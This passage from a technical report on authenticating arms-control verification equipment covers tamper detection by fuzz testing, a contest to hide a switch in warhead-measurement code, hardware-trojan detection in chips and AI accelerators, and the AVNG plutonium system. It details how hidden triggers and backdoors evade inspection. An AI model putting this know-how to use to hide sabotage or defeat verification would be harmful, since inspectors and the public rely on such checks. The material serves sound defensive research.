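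They looked for leaks at the detector's inputs, at its output and wherever a computer processes the data. They also considered signals that someone might trigger from outside the facility, and power interruptions that might leave secret data in memory. They concluded that the host is safest when it builds the machine itself, because its own engineers have no motive to leak secrets.

The two sides' interests conflict over what the machine should be able to detect. Hirsch and colleagues assume that it can detect whether an item is sensitive, so that nobody can measure a warhead in open mode, whereas the PNNL guidelines call for a machine that cannot detect which mode it is in. A separate interlock that can stop a measurement but cannot send anything to the processor might satisfy both requirements.

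### Replaying random settings on a radiation detector

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin-Madison have published an experiment in which tampering was planted in a working radiation detector. The US nuclear weapons agency funded the experiment. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* lists Brotz as a collaborator.

Fuzz testing began in the late 1980s as a quick way to find software bugs. A tester feeds a program random input and sees whether it crashes. In differential fuzz testing, the tester gives the same random input to two versions of a program and compares the outputs. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, apply this to a physical instrument. Their two versions are the same machine before and after the host has had it, and the random inputs are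 its settings:

1. The inspector runs the machine at a secret series of random settings and records the results as a baseline.
2. The host takes the machine away for certification and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides use it to measure the treaty items.
4. The host returns it at once, so that there is no time to undo any tampering.
5. The inspector repeats the series and compares each result with the baseline.

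The inspector can also repeat the series before the treaty measurement, in case the hidden code deletes itself afterwards.

The researchers connected a sodium iodide detector, similar to the one in TRIS, to a small Linux computer and placed a weak caesium-137 source in front of the detector. Each series had 100 measurements of 30 seconds. They varied the amplification and the pulse width, a setting for how the electronics handle each pulse. In one trial they also varied the computer's clock.

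Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched machine never produces the same spectrum twice. To allow for this, Vavrek and colleagues calculate a reduced chi-squared value for each pair of spectra:

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σⱼ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel j in the first and second series, and J is the number of channels, here 1,024. The denominator is the variation that chance would produce. A value near 1 means that the spectra differ about as much as chance would make them, and a much larger value means that something has changed.

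Both kinds of tampering altered a standard software library while the program was running. The measuring program's source code stayed the same, so hashing it would not have detected the tampering. The first kind duplicated a random 10% of the counts during one particular hour. A host could then remove a tenth of the material from a weapon and still get the expected reading. The second kind monitored the total count and added or dropped counts to bring it closer to an expected value.

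| | Triggered by the clock | Triggered by the total count |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold for χ²/ν | 2 | 4 |
| Clean machine | All 100 values below the threshold | Nearly all below, with a probable false alarm on the first |
| Tampered machine | 38 of 100 above | 70 of 100 above |

One alarm is enough to start an investigation, so the test clearly detected both. The clock result is about as expected, since the random times fell between 1 pm and 4 pm and the tampering was active from 2 pm to 3 pm, so about a third of the measurements should have triggered it. Some distortions in the second trial were very large, and in one measurement the tampering removed 56% of the counts.

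The trial gives much less information about false alarms. Vavrek and colleagues attribute the high first value on the clean machine to the detector starting up. They used the higher threshold in the second trial to allow for changes in the surroundings, and describe their adjustments as somewhat ad hoc. They also note that false alarms become more likely as the number of measurements grows. The people who planted the tampering also chose the settings and thresholds, so the experiment was not blind.

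The chance of hitting a trigger depends on the range of settings tested. If the random times had covered a whole week, 100 measurements would have had only a 45% chance of landing in a particular hour. Reaching 95% would take about 500 measurements, or a little over four hours. The narrow range is defensible because an inspector knows when the real measurement will take place. But the host can choose a trigger that depends on a condition the inspector has not thought to vary.

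Vavrek and colleagues describe a switch that turns on only when it detects uranium or plutonium. Such a switch would have stayed off throughout their tests, which used caesium. They suggest testing with standard uranium and plutonium sources, although these are harder to bring to a site. A switch that responded to a feature found only in the host's imitation warhead would go undetected in those tests too.

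Small changes are also hard to detect. If tampering adds a fraction f to the counts in every channel, the formula implies that χ²/ν rises by about f²n/(2 + f), where n is the average number of counts per channel. Duplicating 5% of the counts instead of 10% therefore raises χ²/ν only about a quarter as much, and the inspector would have to measure for about four times as long to see the same rise.

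Temperature can cause a similar change in an honest machine, because it affects the amplification in this type of detector. Vavrek and colleagues limited the problem by running both series in the same place within a few hours, but a real machine might travel to another country between the two. Extra electronics could correct for temperature, but would also give the host another place to hide something. The researchers therefore suggest a detector material that is less sensitive to its surroundings.

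They also propose recording how hard the computer works during each measurement. Code that duplicates counts may have to adjust the recorded times of all the other counts so the intervals still look random, which takes extra processing. Code that only drops counts at random does not have to do this, so the check would help against only some kinds of tampering.

### Why the method needs an untampered baseline

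The procedure begins with a machine that the inspector trusts, and it detects only changes made after the inspector records the baseline. A host-built machine may have contained a hidden switch since it left the factory. The switch would then distort the baseline and the repeat series in the same way, so the spectra would agree and χ²/ν would stay near 1.

The method is also harder to use with an information barrier. The experiment compared full spectra, but Vavrek and colleagues note that information barriers typically release only one to six bits of information. Suppose a switch raises the calculated mass by 10% and the light turns green when that mass reaches 2 kg. The inspector would see the wrong colour only when testing an item between about 1.8 and 2 kg. Designers also tend to give such machines very few adjustable settings, for security, which leaves little to vary. The method therefore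 suits equipment that the inspector supplies, or a host-built machine in open mode if the switch cannot detect the mode.

A later experiment tested detectors against baselines from other detectors instead of their own. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, compared three sodium iodide detectors, one at least forty years old, from two manufacturers. An inspector could keep one detector at home as a trusted "golden copy" and use it to check another that returns from abroad. The inspector could then add tests at any time, such as after learning of a new kind of trigger, and could check detectors that went abroad without a recorded baseline.

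Untampered detectors also differ from one another, which makes the comparison less clear. With no tampering active, most pairs gave values between about 3 and 15, and the normal value changed with the pulse width, so no single threshold would have worked. When the researchers plotted the values against pulse width, they could see the tampered measurements clearly above the rest, but they identified them only by eye. They suggest that more advanced statistical methods could do this automatically.

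The planted tampering was also much cruder than before: it duplicated half the counts on one day of the week. By the formula above, that raises χ²/ν about 21 times as much as duplicating a tenth. A 10% change might be indistinguishable from the normal differences between detectors. Li and colleagues want to measure how well the method works with smaller changes and more detectors.

The method could be useful for host-built equipment if the inspector had a golden copy and good reason to trust it. A second unit from the host's factory might contain the same switch, so the inspector could instead build a copy from the agreed design, or pick a unit at random and examine it thoroughly without destroying it. The replay would then extend the inspector's confidence in that unit to others that cannot be taken apart.

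### A contest to hide a switch in warhead software

The Berkeley and Wisconsin researchers tested a detection method against fairly simple tampering. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers instead tried to hide a switch as well as they could. The contest, which the computer engineer Scott Craver founded, is for short, innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction, and set a problem from arms control.

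Contestants had three months to write the part of an information barrier that compares a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a reference and outputs yes or no. The program had to work properly in ordinary use but output yes under special conditions the host could arrange, even though fissile material was missing. Contestants could assume that nobody had doctored the reference.

Entries earned more points for being short and readable and for using a common method of comparison. The trigger had to be easy for the host to arrange but unlikely to occur by accident. Judges also rewarded errors that a programmer could plausibly explain as honest mistakes. A treaty inspector who found such an error would have trouble proving that the host had meant to cheat.

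Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports that the contest received more than 40 entries, all of high quality. About a third used the same trick, in which unusual data makes a calculation produce an undefined value that the program then treats as a match. Most of these did not make the shortlist. Some needed contrived conditions, and others omitted a routine safety check whose absence an experienced reviewer would notice at once.

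Some entries were triggered by the spectrum itself and others by something in the computer's surroundings, such as a change to its clock. Craver preferred the first kind because it needs no further access to the machine. But inspection specialists told the organisers that they could not rule out the second kind, given who has physical custody of the equipment.

Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won with an entry that, according to his documentation, has 66 lines in three files. Two parts of the program interpret the same numbers in different formats. As a result, the comparison ignores half the spectrum and greatly reduces the difference between large and small counts in the other half. A host could remove most of the fissile material, add another radioactive source and still get a match. Apart from the mismatch, Craver found nothing in the code that looked even slightly suspicious.

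The contest is good evidence that a short program is not necessarily safe. Design rules that keep software small make careful reading possible, but this switch fits in about two pages. The contest is much weaker evidence about how often reviewers would be fooled. The judges knew that every entry contained a trick. They first read the code without the contestants' explanations, but Craver does not say how many tricks they found unaided. The winning entry was also the best of more than 40, so an average attempt would be easier to catch.

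White's tools might have caught the winning entry because they search for definitions that conflict between files, which is close to the mistake Åkesson exploited. An inspector might also have caught it by testing pairs of spectra that differed only in the half that the program ignores, since the program would have declared them a match. Reading each file carefully is a poor way to find this error because each file looks correct by itself.

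The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* states that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control code and no consensus on how to develop trusted software. The contest did not cover hardware. In Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification*, the designers of the $700 Red Pitaya device hope it could support similar challenges covering both software and hardware.

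### What a failed search can prove

A search that finds nothing can prove that a switch is absent only if it covers every place the switch could be. A bit-by-bit comparison does this for a program file, and a formal proof does it for a stated rule. For a complete machine, the inspector can only estimate the probability that there is no switch, which depends on how likely the search was to find one if it was there.

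Suppose the examiners never raise a false alarm, and an inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine contains a switch. If the examiners detect 90% of switches, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If they detect half, it falls to 11%, and if they detect 10%, it falls only to 18%. Without an estimate of the detection rate, the inspector cannot tell which figure applies.

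A second search method may add almost nothing if the host knows both methods, because the host will design a switch to escape both. If the two searches were independent and each found half of all switches, together they would find three-quarters.

Demonstrating a high detection rate takes many trials. If examiners found all 20 planted switches, they would show with 95% confidence that they can find at least 86% of such switches. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, they would have to find 59 out of 59. Even that result would apply only to switches like the planted ones, so the people who plant them need as much skill and freedom as a host's engineers would have.

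## Experiments on finding malicious changes inside chips

A chip is harder to examine than a program because nobody can read its circuits from outside and a thorough examination usually destroys it. Chip researchers have nevertheless published counts of how many planted changes an examiner found, while the weapons laboratories have not.

### From design code to silicon

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in a hardware design language. Software turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Each gate becomes a standard cell, a small ready-made block from a library. More software arranges the cells in rows, fills the gaps with filler cells that do nothing, and routes the wires. The result is the layout, a file that gives the exact shapes in every layer. The factory then builds the transistors at the bottom of the chip and stacks the wiring above them.

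| Where someone adds the trojan | What it leaves to be seen | Check that will not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Design code, or a circuit block bought from another company | Extra logic in the code and the netlist | Comparing the chip with its layout |
| Design software | Gates that the code does not call for | Reading the code |
| Layout file on its way to the factory, or the factory itself | Cells or wires that differ from the original layout | Any study of the original design files |
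| Factory process, with every shape unchanged | Transistors with different electrical properties | Ordinary images of the chip |
| Configuration of an FPGA | A difference from the intended configuration | Images of the silicon |

A trojan may activate after a set number of clock cycles, on a particular input or sequence of inputs, or under a physical condition such as a certain temperature. Some trojans are always active. A trojan may produce a wrong result, leak a secret, remove the protection between programs or make the chip break down early. Inspectors worry most about wrong results, while hosts worry most about leaks. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German supply-chain study, also classifies trojans by their physical form.

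As of 2022, every publicly known hardware trojan came from researchers. *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (Tatum, 2015) repeats an unconfirmed rumour that a backdoor kept a Syrian radar from warning of an air strike in 2007. Researchers have therefore had to test detection methods on trojans devised by academics.

### Searching the design with FANCI

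Waksman's selector circuit, with its 64-bit key, is almost impossible to expose by testing. It is much easier to find by inspecting the circuit, because the extra inputs hardly ever affect anything. Waksman and others at Columbia University built FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), a tool that searches a netlist for such inputs.

For each wire that feeds another, FANCI estimates a control value:

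control value = (combinations of inputs for which flipping the first wire changes the second) / (all combinations)

In an AND gate with two inputs, flipping one input changes the output only when the other input is 1, so the control value is 1/2. In an AND gate with 66 inputs, the other 65 must all be 1, so the control value is 1/2⁶⁵. There are too many combinations to list, so FANCI samples them and flags wires with suspiciously low values for a person to examine. It needs no trusted chip or layout for comparison, which suits an inspector who has only the host's design.

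*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, reports a test of FANCI at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge. The red teams, research groups from several continents, hid one backdoor in each design they submitted. They could invent the design as well as the backdoor, so some of the circuits were new to the Columbia analysts. The organisers asked for modules of at most 10,000 gates with source code and documentation, but accepted larger designs and designs missing source code or documentation. The analysts had about three days in total and spent about an hour per design investigating what FANCI flagged. Red teams earned one point for an undetected backdoor that was often active and up to five for one that would escape even high-quality testing.

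FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor but only a few of the frequently active ones. The three teams that the judges rated best show the pattern:

- The University of Central Florida team built three. FANCI found the one with a 66-bit trigger and missed two that ordinary events, a reset and one phase of the clock, turned on.
- A New York University team built three, two of which the analysts examined after the contest. FANCI detected all of them, though two took considerable manual work.
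- The team from the University of Texas at Tyler spread a frequently active trigger across many storage elements. FANCI does not easily detect this kind, although anyone reading the netlist could see at once that something was wrong.

Ordinary testing should reveal a backdoor that is often active, which makes the misses less serious. Waksman and colleagues recommend using both methods and testing the reset and clock signals especially carefully. The host's operator could easily cause a reset, and an inspector might not think to test what happens after one.

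Every design in the contest contained a backdoor and the analysts knew it, so the contest did not measure the false alarm rate for clean designs. The rules also excluded analogue circuits and triggers that depend on the physical environment. But a radiation monitor has analogue electronics, and the host can influence its input through the object it presents. The time needed to run the checks grew roughly in proportion to the length of the design code. Some modules would have needed more than the three days, so the analysts ran only partial checks on them.

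### DARPA's adversary teams

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the largest known effort to find malicious changes inside chips, the TRUST programme, which began in 2006. The programme aimed to check chips that untrusted companies had designed or made. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) describes three government teams: a red team under MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a team at the University of Southern California that made the test chips, and a team at Johns Hopkins University that defined the scoring. Contractors led by Raytheon developed the detection methods.

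According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, any change to a chip counts as a detection target, whether or not it does harm, so examiners don't have to work out what a change is for. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) sets out the scoring, which applies to individual transistors. In the first phase, contractors had 480 hours to examine a chip of 100,000 transistors. They had to detect 90% of the altered transistors if the factory was untrusted, or 80% if the design process was, and wrongly flag no more than one good transistor in 1,000. To demonstrate the 90% rate with 90% confidence on one chip, the chip had to contain at least 21 altered transistors and the contractors had to find them all.

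By the third phase the figures were 99% detection among 50 million transistors in 120 hours, with one false alarm per million. These are almost certainly targets, although Tatum presents them as the results of a test on a 64-bit adder. The first-phase figures match those that Wilt and colleagues had set in advance, and an adder has far fewer than 50 million transistors. DARPA has published its requirements and named the red team, but apparently has not published how many of the red team's changes the contractors found.

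Collins considered the design stage perhaps the hardest to check. Commercial design software tests whether a circuit does everything its specification requires, but generally not whether it does anything else. The software has many millions of lines of code and may connect to its maker over the internet. Collins suggested comparing the output of tools from different companies, which resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler. In 2008, nobody could verify the configuration loaded on an FPGA without relying on the manufacturer's tools.

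Two netlists can match perfectly even if the chip has been physically changed. The comparison in Tatum's experiments did not check for unwanted capacitance between wires or for wires that were too long or too wide, any of which could make a finished chip fail.

Later programmes also used adversaries. IRIS, which followed TRUST, aimed to work out what a chip does from the chip itself, and USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports a plan for about ten test designs over three years. The university's Information Sciences Institute lists a "black hat" team that builds benchmark trojans for DARPA and another that challenges people who vet FPGA firmware. Neither page gives scores. DARPA did publish the outcome of a contest in which outsiders attacked its secure processors. SoS-VO's *DARPA Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that they found ten vulnerabilities,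 seven of them critical. The contest measured how well the designs resisted intruders, not whether an examiner can find a hidden circuit.

### Comparing real chips with their layouts

The best public figures come from a German and Belgian group, Puschner, Moos and colleagues. Their 2023 paper *Red Team vs. Blue Team* compared four real chips with their layouts. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, ranging from 90-nanometre to the newer 28-nanometre.

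Nobody could alter the finished chips, so the red team altered the design files instead. It replaced some working cells in the files with filler, which made the chips appear to contain added cells, and swapped others for different working cells, which made the chips appear to contain replacements. It made ten changes per chip at random positions, 40 in all among 3.4 million cells. The blue team did not know where the changes were.

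To see the cells, the blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the exposed bottom layer with a scanning electron microscope. A program matched thousands of images to the layout and looked for vias (small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots) where the layout showed only filler. It also compared each working cell with another cell that had the same label.

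Three years later, in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same images with a different method. For each type of cell, they averaged the via patterns of up to 50 examples, which removes most dirt and noise. They then checked whether each cell fitted another type's average better than its own.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
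| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time, 2023 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
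| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 2023 team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dirt. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A clean room and a better microscope would help, though Steffen Becker, a member of the team, told COMPAMED that such a microscope costs millions of dollars.

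The 2026 result is better, but the test was not blind because the 2023 team had already published the answers. The newer method's thousands of false alarms at 65 nm came from bright image flaws that the program misclassified as vias. The older method did well on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

A real trojan would often change several cells, and an examiner needs to find only one of them. But the chances of detecting each cell are not independent, and a capable adversary would choose the changes that are hardest to see, whereas the red team chose its changes at random. A trojan of ten replaced cells could therefore escape more often than about once in 1,000 times, which is the rate we would get by treating the 28 nm result (three of six detected) as an independent 50% chance of detection per cell.

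### Changes that leave no visible trace

Dorschel and colleagues measured how many such choices an adversary would have. They compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored the share of vias that line up. A score of 1 means the two via patterns are identical. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.50 in the 28 nm library. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 1, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97.

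Most of the matching pairs are logical opposites: one cell outputs 1 where the other outputs 0. Even a flawless image of the vias could not distinguish them. Dorschel and colleagues showed in simulation that swapping two or three such cells could disable the protection that keeps ordinary programs from a processor's most privileged functions. They did not manufacture the altered design. They expect the problem of indistinguishable cells to get worse in newer chip generations.

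The designer can remedy this during design by leaving out the nine affected cell types. In a 28 nm design, this increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. An adversary could still insert one of those cells, but the design would no longer contain a lookalike for it to replace. Two governments designing a chip together could easily adopt this rule, but it is not an option for an inspector who receives a finished commercial chip.

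Dorschel and colleagues considered only swaps between cells from the same library. A hostile factory could also change the doping, the small amounts of impurities that control how a transistor conducts, without changing any shapes. Special electron microscopy can show differences in doping, but imaging a whole chip evenly this way would be expensive and difficult.

Both studies examined only the bottom layer, so they would miss a change made entirely in the wiring above it. Both also depend on a trusted layout. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) assume that the original layout is free of backdoors and that the threat comes from manufacturing and transport. In a machine that the host designed, a perfect match would show only that the factory followed the host's layout.

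### Methods that spare the chip

An examiner who destroys a chip to inspect it has to infer the state of the others from that one, so random selection is very important. A nondestructive method could check the chip that the inspector will use.

One such method measures the chip's power consumption, timing or radio emissions and compares them with those of a trusted, or "golden", chip. Extra circuits draw some current even when dormant and can slow the wires they connect to. But two unmodified chips differ slightly too, which hides small changes. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), these measurements typically miss a trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design. On the 28 nm chip, they would miss trojans smaller than roughly 150 to 1,500 cells, and the red team changed only ten. Designers can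 build sensors into the chip to make changes easier to measure, but a hostile factory can alter the sensors too.

The inspector also has to obtain a golden chip. One way is to measure several chips, take them apart to confirm that they match the layout, and keep the measurements as the standard for the rest. The reliability of the standard then depends on how reliable the destructive examination is.

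X-rays can produce a three-dimensional image of a chip's wiring without damaging it. The TRUST programme funded work on this, and USC Viterbi's *Disruptive Electronics* describes images made at a Stanford synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the sharpest X-ray methods still need a synchrotron. Few countries have one, and the host would have to let the equipment travel to one.

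Infrared imaging is far simpler, because silicon is transparent to infrared light and a modified camera can photograph circuits through the back of the chip. But the light's wavelength is about a micrometre, several times the height of a logic cell in the newest chips, so the picture can show whether a large block is missing, moved or added, but not whether someone has replaced a single cell.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Does the chip survive? | What it tends to miss |
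|---|---|---|---|
| Design analysis, such as FANCI | The complete netlist | Yes | Frequently active trojans, and anything added after the design stage |
| Power and timing measurements | A trusted chip | Yes | Trojans thousands of times smaller than the chip |
| X-ray imaging | A trusted layout and usually a synchrotron | Yes | Changes in doping |
| Infrared imaging | A trusted layout or chip | Yes | Changes to individual cells in modern chips |
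| Delayering and electron microscopy | A trusted layout or chip | No | Lookalike cells, changes in doping, and layers that nobody photographs |

Prevention can make up for some of these gaps. A layout with little empty space gives an adversary less room to add circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to secure 7 nm layouts and three attackers tried to exploit the remaining weaknesses. Even the most heavily optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

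### Machine-learning detectors

Many recent detectors use machine learning. Some classify the gates in a netlist, some look for unusual patterns in power measurements, and others recognise cells in microscope images. Recognising cells is the safest of these uses, because the program needs training only on genuine cells, and every chip supplies thousands of examples. Dorschel and colleagues describe work by Vashistha and others that places specially protected training cells in the chip itself, so that the training images have the same flaws as the images being checked and the program needs no golden chip.

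A detector trained on known trojans is much harder to trust. The public collections of example trojans are small, and Waksman and colleagues already called them limited in 2014. If a collection contains many variations on a few designs, a detector can score very well on unseen examples because they resemble the ones it was trained on. A fairer test would withhold an entire type of trojan during training. The Embedded Systems Challenge is still more relevant evidence for an inspector, even though FANCI does no learning, because strangers invented both the circuits and the backdoors.

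The strongest published result on the four-chip images comes from the 2026 method, which uses fixed rules and no training. This is useful in a treaty because host and inspector can both follow why the program flagged a cell. Better machine learning might reduce its false alarms at 65 nm, but no image classifier can distinguish two cells that look identical in the image.

### The size of an AI accelerator

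The 6502 in the Apple IIe prototype has 4,237 transistors. TRUST's most ambitious target was 50 million. Nvidia's Blackwell AI accelerator, in wide use since 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon with a combined area of about 1,600 mm².

At the speed of the 28 nm study, one microscope would need nearly seven years to photograph that area. Blackwell's features are also much smaller. If they are a third as wide, the same level of detail takes nine times as many pixels, and the time rises to about 60 years. This is a rough estimate, because imaging time depends heavily on settings. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from about two minutes to almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip only 1.5 mm square. A state could shorten the work by using many microscopes at once. But the estimate covers only the bottom layer, and checking the wiring would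 mean removing and photographing each layer above it.

Full three-dimensional imaging is even further from this scale. An article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026) describes 1,702 slices, each 5 nm thick, that together span less than a hundredth of a millimetre in depth. The study used the layout as the reference because imaging a second, defect-free sample would have taken too long.

Computing is a smaller obstacle, since Dorschel and colleagues ran their whole analysis on a laptop in about a day or less per chip. The bottleneck would be having people check the alarms. At the 2026 method's false alarm rate for 28 nm, a billion cells would produce about 62,000 false alarms. One person spending a minute on each would need around six months of full-time work.

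Power measurements scale no better to large chips. A trojan one ten-thousandth the size of a Blackwell GPU could contain about 20 million transistors, enough for thousands of copies of the 6502 processor.

An inspector could examine only the accelerator's root of trust, the part that matters most. If it fits within 1 mm², one microscope could photograph its bottom layer in about two weeks on the same assumptions, and the inspector could repeat this on a random sample of chips. The chip's maker would have to supply the layout of that part, which is easier to negotiate than the layout of the whole chip. The examination would not cover the circuits that send the root of trust information about what software the chip is running. A trojan in those circuits could send false information, and even an unaltered root of trust would then sign a false report.

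## A Russian-built plutonium measuring system shown to American observers

The United States and Russia demonstrated plutonium measuring machines to each other. Unlike the researchers in the chip experiments, who could take their samples apart, the visitors had to judge the machines from documents, test measurements and whatever the hosts let them see.

### The American demonstration of August 2000

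The United States acted as host first, when a Russian delegation headed by an official of the Ministry of Atomic Energy visited Los Alamos from 14 to 17 August 2000 to see the machine whose five computers PNNL later criticised. The Americans wanted to show that a machine could measure a secret weapon component without revealing anything about it, and that an inspector could authenticate such a machine.

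The system tested for six attributes, which Bukharin lists in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material*. The item had to contain plutonium, have a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, exceed 500 grams, contain little or no oxide, date from before 1997 and be roughly symmetrical. Experts believed that every intact pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, would have all six.

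The operators first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, a lopsided arrangement of fuel-grade plutonium plates and 1.75 kg of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured a real pit. Finally, still in secure mode, they let the Russians choose one of the unclassified samples to measure again, and the Russians chose the oxide. *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001), published by the US Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering, reports that every light was correct.

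The repeat measurement was probably the visitors' best evidence. The oxide should fail at least one test, so it would have exposed a machine that always showed green in secure mode, but not a switch that worked only for the pit. The Russians also had to take the Americans' word for what the pit container held.

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) report in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that this machine and an earlier prototype from June 1999 both had intermittent faults during development that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The builders spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic data. Nobody had planted these faults, so a machine can behave differently in the two modes without tampering. This weakens any conclusion about secure mode that an inspector draws from open-mode results.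 Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes privately in secure mode, but that would give the inspector another connection to authenticate.

The Russians were interested enough to discuss developing a similar machine jointly in Russia. Bukharin considered the concept and technology generally mature.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the contract

The Russian measuring system grew out of the Trilateral Initiative. Under the initiative, a state would have had no right to take back surplus weapon material once it had placed the material under IAEA monitoring.

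Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered four levels of verification. At the lowest, the IAEA would accept only unclassified material, and at the highest it would follow warheads from when they left their missiles. The parties chose the second level, at which the IAEA would accept secret items without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Green lights would therefore mean only that a container held a certain amount of weapon-grade plutonium.

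Certifying authorities in both countries had said they would approve only equipment supplied by the host, so Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, expected every such machine to come from the country that would use it. He called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task, because the agency's normal methods would not work under these restrictions.

Experts from all three parties wrote the specification for a machine called AVNG, short for a much longer name that refers to its neutron and gamma-ray measurements. The contract dates from 30 November 2001. The United States paid, and VNIIEF, a nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built the machine. (VNIITF, which worked with Sandia on the trusted processor, is a different institute.)

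Parts of AVNG came from the United States. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) reports that Los Alamos was to export the measuring equipment and that VNIIEF had adapted two American analysis programs, one for gamma rays and one for neutrons. The Americans therefore knew a good deal about what the system should contain, but VNIIEF assembled it and had sole access to it before the demonstration.

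The initiative ended in September 2002, less than a year after the contract. Shea recalls that new governments in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In its final report, the working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying the material. This finding rested on designs and American prototypes, since no Russian-built machine existed yet, and nobody had authenticated a host-built machine. *Verification Is Possible* attributes the initiative's end to political change, not to serious objections to its work. The laboratories continued working on AVNG.

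### How AVNG measured plutonium

AVNG tested three attributes of a sealed storage container's contents: whether plutonium was present, whether its mass exceeded 2 kg, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The system occupied a shielded room with one compartment for the detectors and another for the electronics. A hydraulic loader placed the container inside the neutron counter, and the gamma-ray detector measured the container from the side.

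The neutron counter surrounded the container with 164 metre-long tubes of helium-3 gas, set in three rings in polyethylene. The plastic slows the neutrons so that the helium is more likely to absorb them. Each absorption produces an electrical pulse. Computer modelling suggested that the counter would detect about 30% of the neutrons from plutonium in a container.

The total count is a poor measure of mass because neutrons have several sources. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits by itself, it usually releases two or more neutrons almost simultaneously, whereas reactions between plutonium's alpha radiation and oxygen release them one at a time. A multiplicity counter therefore also records how often neutrons arrive in pairs and triples. The computer can use these figures to calculate how much plutonium-240 is splitting.

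The germanium detector supplied the rest. It can separate gamma rays of nearly equal energy, so the computer could recognise plutonium by its characteristic lines and compare the two isotopes using a narrow band near 640 keV. The total mass then follows from

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 / share of plutonium-240

If the neutron counter measures 130 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6.5% of the plutonium, the container holds 2 kg of plutonium. The real calculation must also account for other isotopes that emit neutrons.

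This dependence would help a cheating host, because one false number could change two lights. Suppose a container holds 1 kg of reactor plutonium, 18% of which is plutonium-240. The mass and ratio lights should both be red. If a hidden switch made the gamma-ray program report 6.5% plutonium-240 instead, the ratio would pass, and the calculated mass would rise to about 2.8 kg and pass too, without any tampering with the neutron counter.

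### Two computers and a one-way link

The designers wanted results from open mode to be valid evidence about secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the machine divided the work between two computers. The measurement computer ran the detectors, did the calculations and compared the results with the thresholds. The control computer ran the sequence of operations and received signals from the doors and from sensors that identified the type of container. Information could pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer, so the measurement computer received no signal indicating which mode the machine was in.

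In *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, Razinkov, Livke and colleagues explain that containers for unclassified material had two grooves around the outside. The machine could switch to open mode, and show full data on an external monitor, only when optical sensors in the neutron counter detected these grooves. An operator could not select open mode by hand.

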